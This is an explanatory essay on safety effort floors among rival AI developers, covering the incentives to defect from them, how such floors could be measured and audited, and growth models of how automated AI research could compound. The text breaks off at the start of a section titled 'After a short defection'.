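# How automated AI research raises the payoff from breaking a safety effort floor

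## What is a safety effort floor, and what would a developer gain by breaking it?

A safety effort floor is an agreement among rival AI developers that each will devote at least a set share, s, of its research effort to safety. The rivals are the few companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their research divides broadly into capabilities research, which makes models better at tasks like writing software or proving theorems, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm, for instance by finding out whether a model pursues goals its developers never intended. Both kinds need the same skilled people and chips, so a developer that does more of one usually does less of the other.

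Each company now chooses its own mix of safety and capabilities research, and competition pushes that mix toward capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on slowing AI development, gives the usual reason, which is that a company may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down itself. A floor addresses that worry by having every company give up the same share of research labor at the same time. The diverted labor is the research labor, human or AI, that the floor moves from capabilities to safety. Defection means moving some or all of it back to capabilities while the other companies keep to the floor.

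As of December 2026, no floor binds rival developers.

### The nearest things to a floor

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not set a safety effort floor. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole process. None of these layers sets a minimum of staff, money or computing power for safety, so a company could satisfy all four whether it devoted 2 percent or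 40 percent of its research effort to safety.

The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements; Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they at least have a forum where they could negotiate a floor.

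The closest proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The US government would require each company to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research and to publish the results. The share would start low, perhaps at 5 percent, and rise to about 25 percent once auditors had worked out the details. This would be a legal mandate, though the group thinks coordination between companies might be enough for some of its proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Individual companies have made safety pledges, but one company's pledge does not bind its competitors.

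### What goes into AI research

AI research uses labor and computing power. Research labor is the work of having ideas, writing code, and reading results. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test those ideas. Final training, the run that turns the accumulated methods into a new model, also needs a great deal of computing power. The Anthropic Institute's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides the labor into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure, overseeing training) and research proper (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results).

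When people did nearly all the thinking, a developer could budget for labor and chips separately. That no longer works with AI labor, because an AI researcher is a model running on chips, and every extra copy uses more of them.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives a feel for the price. The company set AI agents an open problem in safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or some $22 per agent-hour. (People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.)

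Safety research by AI agents takes up chip time that could instead go to running capabilities agents, testing ideas or serving paying customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool".

### Staff, agents' time or computing power

The parties to a floor have to agree on what to count. Staff are the easiest to count, and a rule that a fifth of researchers must work on safety would have made decent sense a few years ago, but it makes less sense now. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. A developer in that position could comply with the rule by assigning a fifth of its researchers to safety, even if it gave nearly all of its AI agents to other teams.

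Counting the agents' working time closes that loophole but creates another, because an hour of work from last year's model is worth much less than an hour from the newest one. A developer could therefore meet its quota by assigning its old models to safety work.

Computing power is a single measure that covers AI labor, experiments and training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips, convert different chips into a common unit, publish the breakdown and have an outside auditor check it. The measure leaves out human judgment, which still matters. Anthropic reports that people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust. But auditors would probably have to track computing power anyway. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that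 a developer can get around almost any limit on research inputs by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. That seems right, and it applies to a floor set in staff or agent-hours too.

Whatever unit the floor is measured in, someone has to decide what counts as safety research, and much research advances both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean count any computing work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The AI Futures Project prefers to avoid the question by having companies publish the research that counts toward their safety quota. A company that used the quota for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the findings with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which makes the safety work less relevant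 to their real models.

### A 20 percent floor in numbers

Larsen and Dean illustrate their scheme with an example disclosure for an imaginary company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research. The table compares those figures with two ways of meeting a floor of 20 percent of research effort. It generously counts all of the "other research" as safety.

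| Use of computing power (percent of total) | Example disclosure | 20% floor, taken from capabilities | 20% floor, taken from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 54.4 | 64 |
| Other research, counted as safety | 4 | 13.6 | 16 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 19 | 7 |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 | 7 |

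The company starts with 68 percent of its computing power in research. Safety gets 4 of those 68 points, or about 6 percent of the research total. These numbers are invented, but Gan cites about the same safety share for Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. A 20 percent floor requires 13.6 points for safety, so the company has to move 9.6 points from capabilities research to safety research. Safety research more than triples, and capabilities research shrinks by 15 percent.

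The wording of the floor matters a good deal. If the 20 percent applied to all computing power instead of just the computing power used for research, safety would need 16 more percentage points, and capabilities research would shrink by a quarter.

The last column shows that the company can meet the floor without slowing down at all, by leaving capabilities research at 64 points and moving resources from customers to safety. It would lose most of its capacity to earn revenue, so few companies would go that far, but some could plausibly do it in part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of competing labs in which each lab chooses its capabilities share, safety effort is fixed, and customers get what is left. Imposing a 25 percent safety share on every lab reduces the risk that racing creates from 75.0 to 53.6 percent, while a common rule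 that sets one capabilities share for all of them reduces it to 4.1 percent. The levels depend on the model's pessimistic starting assumptions, but the gap between the two policies suggests that a floor on safety is a weak substitute for a cap on capabilities. In the same model, the White House Accord fails to slow the race because it leaves each lab free to choose its research share.

When the compute for the floor does come out of capabilities research, a developer that breaks the floor gets 9.6 points back. That raises its capabilities compute from 54.4 to 64, a gain of 17.6 percent, or 25 percent if it also abandons its original safety research. Research progress speeds up by less than that. Gan assumes that the pace of progress varies with the square root of research compute, so halving the compute cuts the pace to about 71 percent. On that assumption, 17.6 percent more compute makes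 progress about 8.5 percent faster with the AI's ability held fixed, so the developer gains roughly two and a half days for each month it cheats.

### Two developers and a broken agreement

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are equally advanced and both keep a 20 percent safety effort floor. Alder quietly moves the labor it had diverted to safety back to capabilities. It then gains two and a half days on Birch each month, which puts it about a month ahead after a year. That lead may be worth a lot in a market where many customers switch to the best model.

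Then Birch finds out, perhaps from an auditor or a disgruntled employee, and drops the floor too. Alder keeps the month it has gained but stops pulling away. Both companies are now racing with less than a third of the safety research they had agreed to, and both face the danger from a badly behaved model. The AI Futures Project worries that voluntary agreements on risk levels could collapse this way, with one company's defection sending everyone back to racing.

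A payoff table in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) helps to show why Alder might do it anyway. The article's game is about whether to let AI systems build better AI systems, but it carries over. A player who goes ahead gains 1 and inflicts expected damage r on both players. With r set at 0.7, and defection in place of going ahead, the payoffs are these, with Alder's first:

| | Birch keeps the floor | Birch defects |
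|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps the floor | 0, 0 | −0.7, 0.3 |
| Alder defects | 0.3, −0.7 | −0.4, −0.4 |

Alder gains 0.3 by defecting, whatever Birch does, and Birch faces the same choice. So both defect and end up at −0.4, when each could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if the damage r is between 0.5 and 1. If the damage is smaller, both developers prefer an open race to a floor. If it is larger, neither wants to defect even when the other does. Developers who disagree about the danger may also disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and some people at the event that prompted the article rejected that label outright.

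The table also covers only a single round. In a lasting agreement, Alder has to weigh the early gain against everything it loses once Birch responds, and a floor can add to that loss. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that pause capabilities research and match each other's safety research for as long as both comply. In the model, matched research over a 36-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. A country that breaks the agreement gives up this safer path, so it has less reason to break it. Rival companies would get some of the same benefit if they shared what their safety teams learned.

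### Why automation might raise the temptation

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that kept working through a pause might take the lead. The remark was about a full pause, in which a cheating developer would be the only one still working. Under a 20 percent floor, every developer's capabilities research keeps most of its former pace, and a developer that breaks the floor gains only two and a half days a month.

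A floor is easier to cheat on, though, because a company can label other projects as safety work instead of hiding a data center. On the website for their disclosure scheme, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that robust auditing could limit error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to deceive the auditors. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company could hide more than half of the 9.6 points in the example.

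The gain from breaking the floor may grow as AI takes over more of the research. When people do the research, a developer that diverts a month of their labor to safety loses roughly the capabilities progress they would have made in that month. If AI systems do it instead, part of the lost progress is improvement in the AI researchers themselves, so later work is slower too. By this argument, each diverted month sets the developer back further as automation increases, and the incentive to break the floor rises sharply near the automation threshold, the point at which AI can do nearly all the tasks of AI research without human labor.

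The main objection is that experiment compute is scarce. A thousand brilliant AI researchers achieve little if they spend their time waiting for chips to test their ideas. Anthropic expects the availability of computing power to set much of the pace once AI systems build their successors. It already sees milder versions of the problem, as human review of code has become a bottleneck and staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue. If experiments are the limit, a defector may gain very little from getting diverted labor back. The objection is strongest against a floor that counts only labor, because a floor in computing power also takes chips away from capabilities experiments, and a defector would get those back too.

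## How can AI that does AI research make progress compound?

Progress compounds when research makes the next round of research more productive. The simplest model of this ignores experiment compute and treats research labor as the only input. A developer's progress then depends on how many researchers it has, human or AI, and on how hard the remaining improvements are to find.

### The growth equation

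Software efficiency, A, is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, A has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

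The standard equation for such progress comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt it to AI. With labor as the only input, their version is:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · L^λ

The left side is how fast software efficiency improves. L is research labor, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents matter most here.

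The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much faster research progresses when a developer adds researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the labor doubles the rate of progress. The exponent is probably lower, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.6, doubling the labor makes progress only about 50 percent faster.

The idea-difficulty exponent, φ, determines how the growth rate changes as software improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, θ · A^(φ−1) · L^λ. If φ is 1, A drops out, and the same team delivers the same percentage improvement every year. If φ is below 1, as it usually is, the team's percentage improvement shrinks as A rises, because it has already found the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady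 growth there requires a growing research workforce. AI has followed the same pattern so far, with staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year.

### When the researchers are AI

Automation makes L depend on A. If a developer runs AI researchers on a fixed set of chips, doubling software efficiency halves the computing power each copy needs for the same work, so the developer can run twice as many copies. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to A. Substituting A for L makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate proportional to A^(φ+λ−1).

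Each doubling of A now makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers the growth rate, but it also adds researchers, which raises it. If φ+λ is greater than 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and growth speeds up. If φ+λ is less than 1, growth slows down, even though no human is delaying the research.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the resulting times in months if the first doubling takes a year.

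| Doubling of software efficiency | φ+λ = 1.5 | φ+λ = 1 | φ+λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | 31 | 48 | 87 |

The three developers look identical for the first year, but by the fourth doubling the fast one is progressing eight times as quickly as the slow one.

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. Software efficiency presumably has a ceiling, and the curve only has to fit for a while to be useful. Ord adds a second limit, the generation time, which is how long it takes to turn an improvement into a working AI researcher that can look for the next one. The curve can only become vertical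 if that time shrinks toward zero, but training and testing a model takes time.

In the accelerating case, called a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps speeding up through better software alone, with computing hardware held fixed. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The equation shows why an explosion need not follow, since a developer could automate every research task and still be in the right-hand column.

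Ord also points out that the equation directly models only growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He would call the result a labor explosion. The result may be a lower bound, since a developer can also use its research to make the AI more intelligent. But nobody has a good way to measure how much research a given gain in intelligence is worth.

### Returns to research

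Most of the literature writes the same condition in another form. As long as φ is below 1, φ+λ exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds 1−φ, which is to say when

r = λ / (1−φ)

exceeds 1. This ratio, r, is the returns to research: how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Eth and Davidson, gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months there are two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first of these, four researchers need four and a half months for the second, and progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in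 a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The break-even point, r = 1, is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The returns, r, determine whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, as in the fast column of the table, r is 2 and φ+λ is 1.5. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.75, r is still 2, but φ+λ is only 1.25. The doublings then take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, so progress accelerates much more gently than in the fast column.

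The returns, r, also determine how much research must be automated before progress starts to accelerate on its own. If AI and human labor are interchangeable and can be added together, as Whitfill and Wu assume, and the human workforce stays constant, this happens once AI supplies more than 1/r of all research labor. That threshold is 50 percent if r is 2 and 83 percent if r is 1.2. If r is 1 or less, the acceleration never starts. This is one reason to expect compounding to begin late in the process of automation.

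### Estimates of the returns

The parameter r is useful because it can be estimated from data on human researchers. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, r is about 1.6.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made the estimates that much of the later debate relies on. For each of four fields of software, they found a published figure for how fast efficiency had improved. They counted the authors publishing in each field to measure research effort, then used Bayesian statistics to find which values of r fit. They had much better data for a fifth case, the chess program Stockfish, including 255 measurements of its strength and daily counts of the test games its developers ran.

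| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |

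Four of the five central estimates are above 1. However, each of those four rests on a single growth figure, and three of their ranges (5th to 95th percentile) include 1. The one field with a proper time series comes out below 1. It is also the field where the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other did worst, giving 2.4 instead of 0.8. (Stockfish is an odd comparison in another way, since its measure of effort is computer tests, not people.)

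Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on whom they count as a researcher in the field, and that they had too little data to check that choice. Even so, *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, uses returns of 1.25 by default and cites them as the source. Forethought's report relies on the computer vision figure and concludes that r is probably above 1 for AI software in general. Both draw on the same evidence, so their agreement adds little support.

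*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates returns for language models using two measures of research input. Counting published papers gives returns above 1, and higher than in computer vision. The other measure combines OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, while spending on computing power grew 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. With computing power weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, the paper's formula gives returns of about 0.96. The estimate for language models is therefore above or below the threshold of 1 depending on how research effort is counted.

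The newest estimate, from Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, puts the returns at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year. Since people still do much of the work, they don't assume that AI labor rises in step with software efficiency. They estimate how much more productive research becomes when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. A one-point improvement takes about 15 percent more software efficiency, so with returns of 1, research productivity has to rise by at least 15 percent per point for the acceleration to sustain itself. From surveys of AI engineers, they estimate that it has risen by roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents came into use. The feedback is therefore about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be, and it has been getting stronger.

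That result is uncertain. The same paper lists another estimate in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the returns would be about 2.1 and the bar would drop from 15 to about 7 percent, which AI has already cleared. The true returns could also be lower than estimated, because research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

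### From computer vision to frontier models

The most quoted figure still comes from computer vision, and there are at least four problems with applying it to today's most capable models. Some could make the figure too high for those models, and others could make it too low.

Erdil and colleagues measured how much computing power it takes to train a vision system, but the feedback loop depends on how much it takes to run an AI researcher. A fourfold gain in training efficiency may only reduce the computing power needed to run a model by a factor of two to four, which could cut r by as much as half. But a developer can instead use the more efficient training to build a better model. Each copy of a better model does more research, which raises r by an amount nobody has established.

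Vision researchers also had more powerful chips every year, and part of their progress may have been easy gains that became possible at each new scale. OpenAI measured training efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, compared with nine months in the estimate that Erdil and colleagues used. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays the same, so the 16-month figure may be the better guide.

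The boundaries of a field are also unclear. Modern language models use residual connections, which pass information between layers of a network and owe a lot to vision research, but a count of language researchers misses the people who did that work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a wider count would show research effort growing more slowly, which would raise the estimated returns.

The last problem is the biggest, and better data on vision wouldn't fix it. Jones designed his equation for economies where research inputs grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, they would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could produce any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier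 ones.

I think the vision data is decent evidence that returns in AI are near 1, but very weak evidence about whether they are above or below 1.

### A simulation of the explosion

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how dramatic the result would be if the returns are a little above 1. It simulates what happens after a developer crosses the automation threshold, holding computing power constant. The simulation starts with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labor.

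The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last. This is the same rule as in the table above, where p is λ reduced to account for the part of research that depends on experiment compute. The returns drop by a fixed amount after each doubling, reaching zero when software hits its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the following ranges.

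| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from adding labor, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The speed-up is far smaller than 900 because extra labor has diminishing returns. The speed-up estimate draws partly on interviews with AI researchers. The estimate of the room for improvement comes from comparing AI training with human learning, then guessing how far human learning falls short of the best possible.

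Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting the vision estimate of 1.4. They double it to 2.8 because better training also yields more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute stops growing, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware stays fixed, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software matures. Each step is reasonable, but several change r by much more than the 0.2 that separates the median from 1. A slightly different view of any one step could bring the median below 1, where progress slows down instead of accelerating.

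In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 40 percent, they happen within four months. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in about 20 percent of runs, and within four months in about 10 percent. A year of progress here means the amount that software and hardware together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of it, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, about three years separate GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

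Much of the speed in those results comes from the initial jump rather than from compounding. At the median settings, software doubles about every 11 days right after the threshold. The doubling time shrinks by only about 14 percent over the next eight doublings, then lengthens again as the returns fall below 1. Three years of AI progress takes about ten months, compared with nine if the doubling time had stayed at 11 days. Compounding matters far more in the runs with high returns and a distant ceiling, which produce the most extreme outcomes.

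Two variations barely changed the three-year result. In one, developers have to use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, so that training doesn't hold up faster research. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before the threshold. The second variation raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to about 32 percent, but Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to the higher returns and more distant ceiling they used for it.

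They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Their estimate of the distance to the ceiling involves a lot of guesswork. The main version may also overstate the explosion, because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before the threshold. Holding computing power constant probably understates it, since developers would keep buying chips. The simulated developer never pauses to let people understand what its AI has built or check that it is safe, so the results describe a race with no safety effort floor.

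## What does a month of diverted research labor cost as research is automated?

In the simplest version of the growth equation, a developer loses six days of progress a month under a 20 percent floor, whether people or AI systems do the research. Automation changes how much AI can improve in those six days.

### Six days a month

With labor as the only input, a floor that diverts a share s of it leaves (1−s)L for capabilities, and the growth equation becomes

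dA/dt = (1−s)^λ · θ · A^φ · L^λ

Under the floor, the developer moves at (1−s)^λ times full speed at every level of A. If s is 20 percent and λ is 1, it moves at 80 percent of full speed. In a 30-day month it makes the progress it could have made in 24 days at full speed, so the floor delays it by six days. In general, each month under the floor delays the developer by 1 − (1−s)^λ months.

The degree of automation doesn't appear in that formula. L can stand for people, copies of a model, or both, as long as the floor diverts the same share of each.

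The six days already include the delay from having less AI labor the next month. A developer that improves its AI more slowly has less of it on any given date, but only because it reaches each level of software later. When it reaches a given level, it has exactly as much AI labor as an unrestrained developer had at that level, and it moves at 80 percent of that developer's speed.

The table adds a 20 percent floor to the earlier doubling times, in months, with λ at 1.

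| Doubling of software efficiency | φ+λ = 1.5, no floor | φ+λ = 1.5, floor | φ+λ = 0.5, no floor | φ+λ = 0.5, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Second | 8.5 | 10.6 | 17 | 21 |
| Third | 6 | 7.5 | 24 | 30 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 5.3 | 34 | 42 |
| Total | 31 | 38 | 87 | 109 |

Every doubling takes 25 percent longer under the floor, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

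Diverting researchers loses fewer days of progress if λ is lower, because they were partly duplicating each other's work. The next table gives the days lost per 30-day month. The 5 and 25 percent floors come from the AI Futures Project, and 0.3 is Davidson and Houlden's median for the gain from adding labor.

| Floor | λ = 1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
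| 25% | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The calculations below keep λ at 1, which gives the highest cost.

Suppose Alder breaks the 20 percent floor for a month while Birch keeps it. Alder makes 30 days of full-speed progress and Birch makes 24. If Birch then drops the floor too, it reaches Alder's current level in six days. If Birch stays under the floor, it needs seven and a half, because it covers the same ground at 80 percent speed. (Alder's earlier gain of two and a half days was smaller because it relied on Gan's square-root rule and on a company that already did some safety research.)

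### What six days are worth

The calendar lead is how many days later Birch reaches the same capability. The capability gap is how much better Alder's AI is on a given date. To get from one to the other, multiply the lead by the current speed of progress:

ln(A of Alder / A of Birch) ≈ growth rate × calendar lead

The logarithm is there because growth compounds. Software that improves tenfold in a year improves by about 0.63 percent a day, or about 4 percent in six days. If progress runs twenty times as fast, software improves by more than 13 percent a day, or 113 percent in six days. Alder could then match Birch's AI with less than half the computing power.

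Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows the capability gap from a six-day lead across that range.

| Speed of progress | Software improves 2× a year today | 10× a year today | 50× a year today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 5 times as fast | 6% | 21% | 38% |
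| 10 times as fast | 12% | 46% | 90% |
| 20 times as fast | 26% | 113% | 262% |

The middle column may be too high for a developer whose hardware stays the same. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data and from a few inventions that help more in larger training runs. In one comparison, a modern language model design was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A developer that stops adding chips would lose the gains that depend on larger runs.

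Alder's advantage will also come in short bursts, because developers improve their models in steps. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. If software gains arrive only with a new model every 90 days, Alder gets its new model six days before Birch. For those six days, Alder's software is about 76 percent better than Birch's, and for the other 84 the two companies are level. The average gap is still about 4 percent.

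### Amdahl's law

Whether progress could run ten or twenty times as fast depends on the work that AI can't do. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the relevant argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose a fraction f of a job becomes nearly free. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole job still takes 1−f of the original time, and the speedup can't exceed

1 / (1−f)

If AI takes over 80 percent of the work that researchers do today, research can go at most 5 times as fast. The limit is 10 times at 90 percent and 20 times at 95 percent, doubling each time the remaining human work halves. Automating one more percentage point of the work raises the limit from 5 to about 5.3 at 80 percent, and from 50 to 100 at 98 percent.

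This is why the loss from diverting a month of research labor rises so steeply near the automation threshold. With software improving tenfold a year today, a six-day lead gives an efficiency advantage of at most 21 percent when AI does 80 percent of the work and 113 percent when it does 95 percent. At 99 percent, the formula gives Alder software 44 times as efficient as Birch's, which mostly indicates that the formula is incomplete.

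Developers are probably still on the flat part of the curve. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. If AI did nothing else for the company, the limit at 26 percent would be about 1.35. (AI also speeds up work that people still direct closely, so the real figure could be higher.)

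A developer may cross the steep part quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures automation by the length of the tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On software and research tasks collected by the evaluation group METR, that length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. A developer that starts at 80 percent automation would then reach 92 percent after one doubling, 97 percent after two, and almost 99 percent after three, which would take about 13 months. Its Amdahl limit would rise from 5 to more than 75.

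That calculation uses a sample of 96 tasks and assumes that long tasks follow a regular pattern. The plausible range for each doubling is about 30 to 73 percent of the remaining work. More than half of the trend's pace comes from growth in computing power, so the trend would be slower if hardware were held fixed.

### What flattens the curve

Amdahl's formula makes three strong assumptions: automated work takes no time, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and the tasks left to people never get faster. The first is the least realistic, because somebody has to check what the AI has done, and some automated steps are slow no matter who does them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

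The results change a lot if automated tasks still take even a little time. The table compares Amdahl's limit with two cases in which each automated task takes 5 or 10 percent of its former time. The last column applies Tadepalli's model to a developer with 20 times as much AI labor as human labor.

| Share of today's work automated | Amdahl's limit | 5% of the time remains | 10% of the time remains | Tadepalli's model |
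|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 15 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 20 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 | 6.9 | 21 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 | 9.2 | 21 |

If research still takes 10 percent of its original time after every task is automated, it can never go more than ten times as fast. The last few percentage points of automation then add very little speed, and most of the steep rise near full automation disappears.

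The code-review bottleneck at Anthropic shows how this can happen. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so reviewers had far more to read. But AI can also take over some of the checking. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

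Tadepalli's model drops two of the assumptions, with opposite effects. It allows some substitution between tasks, so a team with plenty of code can get by with somewhat less of the work that only people can do. At 50 or 80 percent automation, research is therefore much faster than Amdahl's law allows. The model also limits AI labor to what a fixed stock of chips can run, so total research can't exceed the output of all the people and AI systems combined, which is 21 times the human staff's output in this example. As a result, the curve rises early and flattens well before the threshold.

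*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work done with AI. It also mentions the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to that law, which is that people who get a faster machine often take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A developer could likewise reorganize its research around the tasks that AI has sped up, and then today's division of labor would be a poor guide to the limit on the overall speedup.

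The delay also depends on which labor the floor diverts. In Tadepalli's model, a floor that takes a fifth of both human and AI labor cuts research by exactly a fifth, as in the six-day calculation. But if AI labor is plentiful and research moves only as fast as people can do the last 10 percent of tasks, diverting a fifth of the AI labor causes almost no delay, while diverting a fifth of the people causes nearly the full six days. At that stage, a developer would gain little by breaking a floor measured only in agents' working time. Once AI can do nearly everything, diverting AI labor causes most of the delay.

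All of these figures describe how fast researchers work, and overall progress may speed up by much less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the speed of AI progress. It puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eight, while an estimate from Anthropic implies a figure closer to 40. A shortage of compute for experiments could account for much of the difference between faster work and faster progress, and the labor-only equation leaves out that shortage.

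### After a short defection

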